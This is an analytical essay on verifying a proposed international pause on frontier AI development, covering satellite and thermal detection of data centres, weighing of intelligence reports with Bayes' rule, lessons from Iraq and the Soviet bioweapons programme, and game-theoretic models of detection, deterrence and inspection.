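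Satellite images can reveal a lot about large sites. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts look for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations, and compare images over time to date the land clearing, the roofs and the end of construction. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* combines images with regulatory filings and information about chips to estimate that one Nebraska site holds 199,000 H100-equivalents and has 237 megawatts (MW) of power for its computers. It names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this "speculative", even though the owner is a public company in a country with open permit records.

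Analysts also can't tell from images whether chips are working together. Epoch AI's public directory, *Data Centers*, generally treats buildings less than 10 kilometres apart as one site, but notes that they may not be networked. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch has acknowledged that even a perfect analysis might not reveal who uses a data centre or how much. Records are less complete in the places an enforcer would worry about most. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, warns that some countries deliberately underreport their computing projects, and that the resulting gaps are worst for China.

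Heat can show whether a finished building is in use. SynMax, a company that sells such monitoring, flew a thermal camera over a 50 MW unit that was due to start in October 2025. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* reports that cooling equipment covered the roof but was cold throughout, so the unit was not yet running. An analyst with only a satellite image could have counted it as working capacity.

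Electricity records reveal steady, heavy loads, which are typical of data centres but also of aluminium smelters, paper mills and large hospitals. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that even inspectors who know a building holds AI chips would find it difficult to tell from power consumption what the chips are doing if a capable state is trying to mislead them. The task becomes more feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code, because they can then learn what pattern of power consumption a known workload produces.

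People are the most direct source of information about what computing power is being used for. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to the frontier of AI, which is few enough for a programme of interviews. He also proposes paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The SEC gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has awarded more than $2 billion since 2010. Such rewards would bring in more true reports, but probably more false ones too, so the enforcer would have to give each report less weight. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblowing unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

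Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could count chips and install cameras without any new technology, provided the host country lets them in. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its members the right to demand challenge inspections, which the host may not refuse, but according to Scher, no member has ever used this right.

### The 10,000-chip estimate and Plan A's hidden project

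Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. At that size, operators tend to use cooling towers or large water-cooled plants. Such equipment stands out on a building of about 2,000 square metres, because only 3 percent of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. At a tenth of the computing power, the cooling equipment looks like that of a supermarket or hospital.

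The 10 MW limit comes from a single test. Joshua Clymer's Data Center Classifier (2025) recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on one open-source analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Their 10 MW figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. If a state is trying to, they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be hard to conceal.

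*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a later version of Scher and Thiergart's report, is more pessimistic about searching for buildings. It estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW of power, while some 500 data centres worldwide already exceed 10 MW. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory, because there are few producers to watch.

The 10,000-chip figure will also need regular revision, even if satellites and analysts stay the same, because the satellite limit depends on heat and newer chips do more work for the same heat. The 2025 version of Scher and Thiergart's report cites an improvement of about 1.6 times a year in performance per watt. At that rate, a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today would hold about 41,000 in three years. Epoch's projection for Omaha implies a similar pace, from 840 H100-equivalents per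 megawatt in September 2026 to about 2,290 in the third quarter of 2028.

Plan A's hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of some 200 million worldwide, which is much larger than any of these limits. The AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects, as quoted by a commenter under *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates with 80 percent confidence that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. With that world total, the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

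The commenter gives the median as 1.5 million, three times the 500,000 that the scenario assumes. A reply explains that the 1.5 million figure does not yet allow for detection. The AI Futures Project writes that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. An enforcer that planned around 500,000 should therefore check whether its plans would still work against a project several times as large.

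Research needs far less hardware than a large training run. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. He considers clusters that small effectively undetectable, so an agreement that also restricts research would have to rely mostly on people to reveal violations.

### How far one report should move the estimate

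Suppose the enforcer starts with a 2 percent probability of diversion, and a technician then tells one of its embassies that he installed AI chips in an undeclared hall. Analysts think they would receive a report like this in 60 percent of cases where diversion was under way, and in 5 percent of cases where it wasn't. The report is twelve times as likely if diversion is real, and this factor is called its likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by it, where the odds are the probability of diversion divided by the probability of innocence:

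$$\frac{0.02}{0.98} \times \frac{0.60}{0.05} \approx 0.245, \qquad P(\text{diversion} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{0.245}{1.245} \approx 0.197$$

The probability of guilt has risen almost tenfold, to 0.197, but the suspect is still about four times as likely to be innocent as guilty. With the losses given earlier, this probability is just below the threshold for covert disruption.

Next, an allied intelligence service passes on a second report of the same hall. If it came from a different person who was just as reliable and knew nothing of the first report, the odds would rise by another factor of twelve, to 2.94, and the probability to 0.75. A strike would then have the lowest expected loss. But if the ally's source is the same technician under another code name, he would have told both services the same story whether or not it was true. The second report then has a likelihood ratio of 1,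 and the probability stays at 0.197. An enforcer that treated the two reports as independent would bomb a suspect it would otherwise tolerate.

More often, sources overlap only in part. Two engineers may have heard the same rumour, or an analyst may read a blurry image as a data centre because an informant said there was one. The weight of the second report depends on how much more likely it is, given the first, when diversion is real than when it isn't. If those chances are 90 percent and 60 percent, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and the probability of diversion rises from 0.20 to only 0.27.

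This is a good reason to want the six "largely independent" layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose, which include security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between them, and sensors that measure power use. A sensor and a defector are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. But they also count whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers, and one engineer could be the source for all three.

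The result also depends on the starting probability. An analyst who began at 10 percent instead of 2 would be at 57 percent after the technician's first report. Two analysts could therefore agree on how reliable the technician is and still recommend different responses.

### Coe and Vaynman on why innocent states refuse inspectors

An innocent state may not welcome inspections, even though they provide such good evidence. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Two rivals could save money by agreeing to limit their weapons, but each would need to see enough of the other's forces to be sure of compliance. Seeing that much could also show it where those forces are and how to defeat them. Sometimes no level of access is enough to prove compliance without also putting the inspected state at risk.

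Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off among the great powers between the world wars, between the superpowers in the Cold War, and in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. They calculate that these arms races account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but three are too few to establish how often the trade-off is the main obstacle to an agreement.

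Satellites made some Cold War limits possible because they could count missile silos without exposing how the missiles' guidance worked. In a data centre, proving compliance may mean revealing the secret itself. If the armed forces used 20,000 of a site's 100,000 H100s to simulate missile defence, inspectors who checked every computation would learn about the simulations. If the agreement exempted the military section instead, those 20,000 chips could at peak speed perform $10^{24}$ operations, the MIRI draft's limit on a training run, in about 14 hours. The owner can avoid this choice by separating military from civilian work, but mixed use is cheaper.

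Several groups are looking for technical ways to reveal compliance and nothing else. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) sets the same aim for verification. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting connection speeds. Inspectors might let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. The slow connection would be enough for answering users' questions in text but not for joining a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the hardware but not the code. Another approach is to rerun a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, though Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order".

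Most of these methods need years of development. Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that research and policy changes made now could reduce the security concerns before states negotiate. If that work succeeds, Coe and Vaynman's trade-off becomes less severe for compute than for older weapons, but nobody has yet tested these methods against a determined state.

Until then, a refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of diversion. If a guilty state would refuse 95 percent of the time and an innocent state with military secrets would refuse 60 percent of the time, a refusal would raise the probability of diversion from 0.20 to only 0.28.

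### Iraq before 2003

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country. Its *Comprehensive Report* (2004) concluded that in 1991 Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme. The searchers found some old chemical munitions but no stockpile.

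Part of the error came from treating missing records as evidence of hidden weapons. Iraq had destroyed many weapons in secret and documented it badly, so UN inspectors couldn't reconcile what it had made with what it could prove it had destroyed. One discrepancy came to about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. In February 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, warned the Security Council against concluding that the agent existed just because it was unaccounted for, though he didn't rule it out. Gaps like this were likely whether Iraq had kept the weapons or destroyed them without keeping good records, so they were weak evidence for either.

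The belief that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested almost entirely on one Iraqi refugee in Germany, code-named Curveball. A US commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb examined the case in its *Report to the President* (2005). German intelligence had refused to let the Americans question him directly, but about a hundred reports based on his claims circulated in Washington. US agencies cited other sources in support, including one the Pentagon's intelligence agency had already identified as a fabricator. When CIA officers finally questioned Curveball in 2004, he couldn't explain the contradictions in his story.

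Satellite images also misled analysts, who saw what seemed to be increasing activity at suspected chemical weapons sites, including trucks they associated with chemical munitions. The commission found that the United States had also started photographing these sites more often, which could have produced the apparent increase by itself. An enforcer that orders more images of a suspect's data centres would likewise see more construction, so it should compare the number of sightings with the number of pictures.

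The dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes was about their purpose. The CIA believed they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, while centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were more suitable for artillery rockets. The Iraq Survey Group later found that they were probably for rockets. Both sides already knew that Iraq was buying the tubes, so further proof of the purchases would not have helped resolve the dispute.

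The US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2004) used the term "layering" for analysts' habit of building one judgement on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. An analyst would make this error by concluding that a prohibited project is 90 percent likely to exist because chips are 90 percent likely to be missing. The British inquiry led by Lord Butler (2004) also detected an overreaction to earlier mistakes. Western agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and didn't want to do so again.

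A stockpile that Iraq had hidden would have left different evidence from one it had destroyed. Destruction leaves residue and bomb fragments, and inspectors were digging up fragments at one site in early 2003. A live stockpile needs storage, guards and maintenance workers. Inspectors made more than 700 visits in less than four months and found no stockpile. If the probability that Iraq had one was 90 percent before the search, finding nothing lowers it to 73 percent if such a search would miss real weapons three times in ten, and to 47 percent if it would miss them one time in ten. Either probability would have justified less certainty than the governments expressed.

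### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded the weapons programme that the treaty banned. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes whose cover was civilian work on medicines and vaccines. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas write in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) that the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Western agencies had suspected violations for years but greatly underestimated the scale. The treaty provided for no routine inspections, and a fermenter for vaccines looks much like one for weapons in overhead imagery.

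An anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979 offered an early chance to learn more. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while US agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, considered the meat explanation plausible for years. After the Soviet collapse, he went to the city with a team and helped disprove it.

*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind from the laboratory, and animals had died farther along the same line. Contaminated meat would have caused cases wherever people bought or ate it. Tissue preserved by Russian pathologists also showed that victims had inhaled the bacteria. Either finding could have shown in 1979 whether the cause was meat or a release from the laboratory, if outsiders had been able to see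 the evidence.

Proof of the leak would still not have revealed the size of the programme. Its size became much clearer in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He knew what the work was for and gave the British and Americans specific places and equipment to ask about, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts denied having a weapons programme, but the visitors saw equipment, including chambers for testing aerosols, that was hard to explain as civilian work. In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had existed.

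Pasechnik and Curveball were both insiders with alarming stories, and a government would have struggled to tell from the stories alone which man to believe. Visits to the Soviet institutes produced evidence that didn't depend on Pasechnik's honesty, while the apparent support for Curveball came largely from other weak sources. A technician who reports a hidden data centre is therefore most useful if he provides details that the enforcer can check without him, such as the address of a building whose roof should be warm, or serial numbers that a chipmaker can match to its sales records.

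## When to wait for better intelligence

Checking a technician's story about a hidden data centre can take weeks or months, and if the story is true, the data centre keeps running in the meantime. An enforcer should therefore wait only if what it learns is likely to improve its decision enough to outweigh the harm from the delay.

### What a report is worth

The value of information is the reduction in expected loss from choosing a response after a report arrives instead of before. *The Value of Information in Retrospect* (2018) states the usual rule that a new source of data is worth getting if it is expected to reduce that loss by more than it costs.

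In the example with three responses, suppose the enforcer puts the probability of diversion at 0.30. Covert disruption has the lowest expected loss, 22.5, compared with 30 for accommodation and 48 for a strike. The enforcer could also wait for a strong source that raises an alarm in 80 percent of real diversions and 10 percent of innocent cases.

| Report | Chance of this report | Probability of diversion afterwards | Best response | Expected loss |
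|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.31 | 0.77 | Overt strike | 29.0 |
| No alarm | 0.69 | 0.09 | Accommodation | 8.7 |

Weighting each loss by the chance of its report gives $0.31 \times 29.0 + 0.69 \times 8.7 \approx 15.0$. The source is therefore worth $22.5 - 15.0 = 7.5$.

If the enforcer waits for the report, it no longer uses covert disruption. That was the best compromise while it couldn't tell whether the state was guilty, but after either report it can judge guilt well enough for another response to be better. Acting at once would have meant a 70 percent chance of sabotaging an innocent state. Waiting instead means a 7 percent chance of bombing an innocent state and a 6 percent chance of leaving a real diversion alone.

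A weak source is worth almost nothing here. If it detects 60 percent of diversions and gives false alarms in 30 percent of innocent cases, an alarm raises the probability of diversion to 0.46, where covert disruption is still the best response. Silence lowers it to just under 0.20, where accommodation is barely better. The expected loss falls from 22.5 to 22.35, a gain of 0.15. A perfect source would cut the loss to 6, so no source can be worth more than 16.5. *ECE 307*, an engineering decisions course at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, uses the same ceiling to work out the most an investor should pay an expert.

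An intelligence report that can't change the response has no value, however accurate it is. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), a paper about AI agents that check their stored memories, proves this and credits the idea to Howard (1966). If the enforcer will bomb the building whatever the report contains, the enforcer's average loss is the same with or without the report. Governments often want more evidence for a decision they have already made because they have to defend it, but this calculation leaves out that political benefit.

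The same paper warns against judging checks one at a time, because an intelligence service that did so could reject sources that are useful together. The technician's report in the earlier example left the probability of diversion just short of the threshold for covert disruption, so it was worth nothing on its own. A second independent, equally reliable witness would also have been worth nothing alone. Together, the two could justify a strike, and the prospect of hearing from both cuts the expected loss from 2.0 to about 1.6.

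### What delay costs

Suppose that waiting for the strong source adds some amount $d$ to the loss from a real diversion, whichever response follows, and costs nothing if the suspect is innocent. Since the probability of diversion is 0.30, the expected cost of waiting is $0.30\,d$. Waiting pays when

$$0.30\,d < 7.5 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad d < 25$$

For the weak source the limit is 0.5, so an enforcer should hardly wait for it at all. The limit also depends on how suspicious the enforcer already is:

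| Probability of diversion before the report | Value of the strong source | Most that delay can add to the loss from a real diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 3.5 | 35 |
| 0.20 | 8.4 | 42 |
| 0.30 | 7.5 | 25 |
| 0.50 | 6.5 | 13 |
| 0.69 | 9.6 | 14 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The source cannot change the best response when the probability of cheating is 0.02, where accommodation is best even after an alarm, or 0.95, where a strike is best even after silence. It is worth most near the two thresholds, 0.20 and 0.69, where the enforcer is indifferent between neighbouring responses. *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (2008) derives a related result for a choice between two actions: an imperfect source is worth most, relative to a perfect one, when the decision maker is indifferent between them. But the longest delay an enforcer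 should accept at 0.69 is only a third as long as at 0.20, because the delay is much more likely to be helping a real cheater.

These figures assume that losses from delay build up steadily. The loss may instead come all at once, when the project finishes and no response can undo it. If a real diversion then causes a loss of 100 units whatever the enforcer does, the expected loss from waiting for the strong source is 30 if the response window closes first and 15 if it stays open. Immediate covert disruption has an expected loss of 22.5, so waiting is better as long as the chance of the window closing first is below one half. For the weak source, that chance must be below 2 percent.

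Israel faced this kind of deadline at al-Kibar, where it could estimate from the pace of construction when the reactor would start. A secret AI project may have no such visible signs of progress. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that works on a nuclear weapon while a rival watches with imperfect intelligence. Without a deal, the rival waits until the weapon seems imminent and then attacks. Waiting makes sense in the model, but the rival can still be surprised by a finished weapon or start a war by mistake.

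*Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012) presents an earlier version of the model and attributes much of the variation in what states do over time to chance in when the programme makes progress and when the other side finds out. A government can therefore follow the best available rule and still act too late, so a bad outcome is poor evidence that it should have acted sooner.

### Why the response window shrinks during a pause

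In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how long the response window might last under an agreement to pause AI development. Gan presents the model as a test for agreements like Plan A, which pauses frontier development from 2035 to 2040. The numbers describe a scenario, and several come from the AI Futures Project's judgements.

The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop making their AI systems more capable but continue safety research and keep adding chips. If the follower secretly resumes capability research, it progresses by doing its own research and by picking up ideas that leak from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month and accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

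Because the leader has stopped, there is less left to copy as the follower gets closer, and it has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. If that research ran at a constant speed, the catch-up time would be

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

where $G$ is the gap in capability, $a$ is the progress the follower makes each month through its own research, and $\delta$ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If diffusion starts out contributing about four times as much as the follower's own research, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead. A six-month lead therefore gives the leader about twelve months.

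The twelve-month catch-up time shrinks because the follower's stock of chips grows. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so the speed doubles every year. A follower that waits a year before cheating does its own research twice as fast. But ideas leak no faster than before, so the catch-up time falls by less than half, from 12 months to 8.61. After a two-year wait, it is 5.74 months. Meanwhile, the gap between the two countries' best systems stays the same, so an enforcer that watched only the gap would not see the catch-up time falling.

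For the leader to restart while still ahead, the time it takes to detect the cheating, $D$, and the time it takes to respond, $\ell$, must satisfy

$$D + \ell < T$$

unless the pause is due to end sooner anyway. A rule that gives inspectors a year to find a violation is good enough at the start. A year later, an inspector who finds one after ten months has met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month earlier. Gan takes the idea from a 1989 US government paper on verifying START, the treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. The paper distinguished collecting information about cheating from judging its strategic significance and from having countermeasures ready in time.

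Whatever is left of the window after detection and response is the time available for checking. Suppose the first alarm comes five months after the cheating starts, and restarting takes one month:

| Months into the pause when cheating starts | Catch-up time (months) | Time left to check the alarm (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 4.3 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 2.6 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.1 |
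| 24 | 5.74 | None |

If an enforcer had time to wait for a second witness in the first year, by the end of the second year it would have to either act on the word of one witness or learn of violations earlier.

### How a one-in-three chance of detection can deter

The follower also has to decide whether cheating is worthwhile. Gan gives each country four possible payoffs, before the cost of monitoring:

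| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other side doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both comply | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other side breaks out | 0.6 |

These payoffs assume that survival is worth 1 and strategic control over the outcome is worth 4. They also assume a chance of catastrophe and other losses. For example, when both sides comply, they share control equally, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, and the pause lowers each side's payoff by 0.2, so each gets $0.9 \times (1 + 2) - 0.2 = 2.5$.

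If the leader detects the cheating in time, it restarts, and both countries end up racing. A follower with a chance $q$ of being caught in time does no better by cheating than by complying when

$$3.2\,(1-q) + 1.0\,q \le 2.5 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q \ge \frac{0.7}{2.2} \approx 0.32$$

The follower gains only 0.7 over compliance if a breakout succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails, because it already does well under the agreement. With a 32 percent chance of being caught, the expected gain and the expected loss are equal.

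At a 32 percent chance of detection, the minimum needed for deterrence in the model, a follower that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Its leaders might cheat because they overestimate their ability to hide the project or value control more than the model assumes. Doubling the value of control from 4 to 8 raises the minimum to 50 percent. The 32 percent threshold is therefore a poor safety standard for an enforcer that regards a single successful breakout as a catastrophe.

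Better monitoring costs more, and neither country will pay more for it than it gains from the agreement. Gan measures monitoring by the average number of findings a month that it would produce if a country were cheating. Findings come at random, so with $m$ findings a month and a window of $w$ months, the chance of at least one in time is $1 - e^{-mw}$. Deterrence requires

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2.2/1.5)}{w} \approx \frac{0.383}{w}$$

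At the start, with a 12-month window, this rate is 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. Each country's payoff is 1.5 higher from cooperation than from racing. Monitoring that produces $m$ findings a month lowers its payoff by $27m$, so it will accept monitoring only up to $1.5/27 \approx 0.056$ findings a month.

The two limits meet 18.9 months into the pause, when the window is 6.89 months long. At month 18, each country still gets 1.04 from the agreement after subtracting the burden of monitoring, slightly more than the 1.0 it would get from racing. At month 24, inspectors could still monitor closely enough to deter cheating, but that would leave each country with only 0.70, so both would rather race.

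Neither country will pay for enough intelligence to make an agreement much safer. Keeping the chance of a successful breakout below 10 percent at the start would take 0.19 findings a month, about three and a half times as many as either will pay for. Even if both paid their maximum, a breakout would succeed about half the time.

Gan's result also shows only that cooperation is possible when monitoring is good enough. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium in the model under those conditions, because a country that expects the other to race does better by racing too.

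### When restarting is a credible answer

Deterrence fails if the follower doesn't believe the leader would restart. The threat is credible here because, after a finding, the leader gets 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from continuing to wait. Monitoring costs don't affect this choice because the leader has already paid them. Racing recovers half of the control over the outcome, which is worth 1.2 after allowing for a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. It also adds 0.6 in development costs and loses the leader 0.2 by putting its survival at greater risk.

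The leader's threat to race becomes less credible as AI becomes more dangerous. In Gan's main scenario, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At that risk, the control the leader would recover by racing is worth only 0.4, less than the extra development cost alone. The leader would therefore rather let the follower go ahead, and no amount of monitoring can deter a follower who knows this.

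Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable. In Gan's calculation, the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation can then be sustained until month 10.4. If AI is much safer, with a 28 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, the threat is credible from the first day. But the agreement prevents less harm, so the countries will pay less for monitoring, and cooperation can be sustained for only a tenth of a month. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 5.3 months.

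A government that shared the MIRI staff's fear of extinction would be among those who most want an agreement, but it could hardly threaten to build superhuman AI in response to cheating. It would need a punishment that didn't involve resuming the race.

### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and small changes to such inputs greatly shift the last date at which cooperation can be supported. If the leader would win 60 percent of the control in a race instead of 50, the follower gains less from cooperating and the date falls from month 18.9 to month 2.9. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the date from month 18.9 to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start. That cost includes only money and effort, not the military secrets that inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider a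 major obstacle to arms control. Including the risk to those secrets would make the date earlier.

The follower is also weak. Its own research achieves only what 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would, and it keeps up mainly by copying. If that figure were about 18 percent, with correspondingly less copying, cooperation would end after 2.5 months. A follower still six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could never start at the baseline cost of monitoring. The 18.9-month date is therefore a poor guide to an agreement between two countries with large AI industries of their own.

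Another doubtful assumption is that the leader loses its position as soon as the follower passes its paused systems. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes them, but the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and still reaches the final milestone first. The follower's breakout would matter only if it could use its temporary lead for something decisive, such as a cyberattack or a military advantage. If only finishing first mattered, the leader could wait much longer.

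Findings in the model are public and always true. A real enforcer would start with something like the technician's report and would have to check it, which uses up part of the window. A one-month delay between a finding and a restart moves the last supportable date from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. But if the enforcer acted without checking, a false alarm would end the pause between two countries that were both complying.

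The game also covers a single round of decisions at one review date. A country that starts cheating can't stop, and the other can't punish it in later rounds. Gan notes that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, because a country that cheats today would give up the benefits of future agreements. For a five-year pause with regular reviews, leaving out repeated renewals is a serious limitation and probably makes the model too pessimistic.

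The assumed pace of hardware growth may also be too fast. Doubling every six months is a fourfold increase each year, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of computing power has grown about 2.2 times a year and expects larger build-outs to take longer. At 2.2 times a year, the follower would need about 21 months to double its research speed instead of 12. One company's growth is a rough proxy for a country's, but the difference is large, and Gan finds that the date depends most on the growth of computing power and the cost of monitoring.

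A compute-limit agreement could directly slow the growth of a violator's computing power by capping the number of chips. A state that secretly uses its declared data centres for prohibited research benefits from every chip it adds to them, but a state with a hidden stockpile benefits from delay only if it can keep adding to the stockpile. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if no new chips can enter unmonitored channels, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. A stockpile of 500,000 H100-equivalents would then stay that size or shrink as chips failed, giving the enforcer more time to investigate, though better algorithms could still make those chips more useful.

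The only response in Gan's game is to restart one's own AI programme. A treaty body has no such programme, so it would have to slow the cheater down instead. In the model, cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, while halving the rate at which ideas leak from the leader lengthens it to 14.9. An enforcer that needs more time to check a report might therefore gain more from better security at the leading companies than from modest sabotage of the suspect. Better security would also harm nobody if the suspect turned out to be innocent.

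## How the suspected state adapts to being watched

Apart from Gan's model, the calculations so far assume a fixed probability of diversion. But a government considering hiding chips will base its decision partly on how it expects its rivals to respond to an alarm.

The earlier enforcer with no covert option should strike when the probability of diversion exceeds $3/7$, or about 43 percent. An alarm from its strong source raises that probability from 10 percent to 47 percent, so the enforcer should strike after every alarm. Suppose the suspect gains 5 from a diversion that goes unanswered, loses 10 whenever it is struck, guilty or not, and gets 0 otherwise. If every alarm brings a strike, the suspect's average payoff is $0.2 \times 5 - 0.8 \times 10 = -7$ from diverting and $-1$ from complying, so it complies.

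That makes the 10 percent estimate wrong. The true figure is zero, so every alarm is false and every strike hits an innocent state. An enforcer that realizes this will stop striking. Diversion then becomes safe, so the suspect will start to divert.

### An inspection game with false alarms

Games with this circular structure are called inspection games. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) define them in *Inspection games in arms control* as models in which an inspector checks whether someone is keeping a legal obligation that they may want to break. The usual solution is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses between its options with probabilities that leave the other side nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

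Let $h$ be the chance that the source detects a real diversion and $f$ the chance of a false alarm. The suspect diverts with probability $p$, and the enforcer strikes after an alarm with probability $r$. Diverting is worth $5(1-hr) - 10hr$ to the suspect, and complying is worth $-10fr$. The suspect is indifferent between them when

$$r = \frac{5}{15h - 10f}$$

The enforcer is indifferent between striking and holding back when an alarm leaves the probability of diversion exactly at its threshold:

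$$\frac{ph}{ph + (1-p)f} = \frac{3}{7} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p = \frac{3f}{3f+4h}$$

After silence the probability is well below the threshold, so the enforcer does nothing. Here are the results for the strong source and for the weak one from the previous section:

| | 80% detection, 10% false alarms | 60% detection, 30% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| How often the suspect diverts | 8.6% | 27% |
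| Share of alarms answered by a strike | 45% | 83% |
| Strikes on an innocent state, as a share of all cases | 4% | 18% |
| Diversions that escape a strike, as a share of all cases | 5% | 14% |
| Enforcer's expected loss | 8.6 | 27.3 |
| Suspect's expected loss | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Both sides do better when the enforcer has the better source. If the probability of diversion stayed at 27 percent, switching to that source would gain the enforcer 13.1 units. The enforcer actually gains 18.7, because the suspect also diverts less.

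An alarm from the better source is no more convincing, though, because the suspect cheats less often when the source is good. The probability of diversion after an alarm is 43 percent with either source. O'Neill makes a related point in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* about American officials who wanted unambiguous evidence of Soviet compliance. Suspicious evidence from a reliable system deserves more trust, but the other side would be less likely to cheat under such a system, so a better system can produce more ambiguous evidence.

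The formulas also show that each side's behaviour depends on the other side's losses. Doubling the suspect's loss from a strike, from 10 to 20, leaves the rate of diversion at 8.6 percent and cuts the share of alarms answered from 45 to 28 percent. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) credits this idea to George Tsebelis, who argued that heavier penalties change how often the authorities enforce a law but not the crime rate. But in the version of the inspection game that the paper solves, the inspector collects the fine, so a heavier fine gives it more reason to inspect and violations fall. A state that carries out a strike collects no fine, so Tsebelis's version is closer to this case.

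False alarms turn out to matter more than missed diversions. Raising detection from 80 to 90 percent lowers the rate of diversion from 8.6 to 7.7 percent, while halving false alarms to 5 percent lowers it to 4.5. If there were no false alarms at all, an alarm would be proof, the enforcer would always act on it, and the suspect would never divert as long as the source caught more than a third of diversions. (Gan's minimum of 32 percent comes from a model in which every finding is true.)

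The 45 percent can be read as the suspect's estimate of what a foreign government will do, since no cabinet decides on an air strike at random. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, offer a similar interpretation of a state that arms itself at random in their model. They suggest that the state knows its own costs and arms only if they are low enough, while its rival, which can't see those costs, has to treat the choice as random. In the same way, the suspect may not know how much the foreign government dreads a war this month.

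### When no response rate can deter

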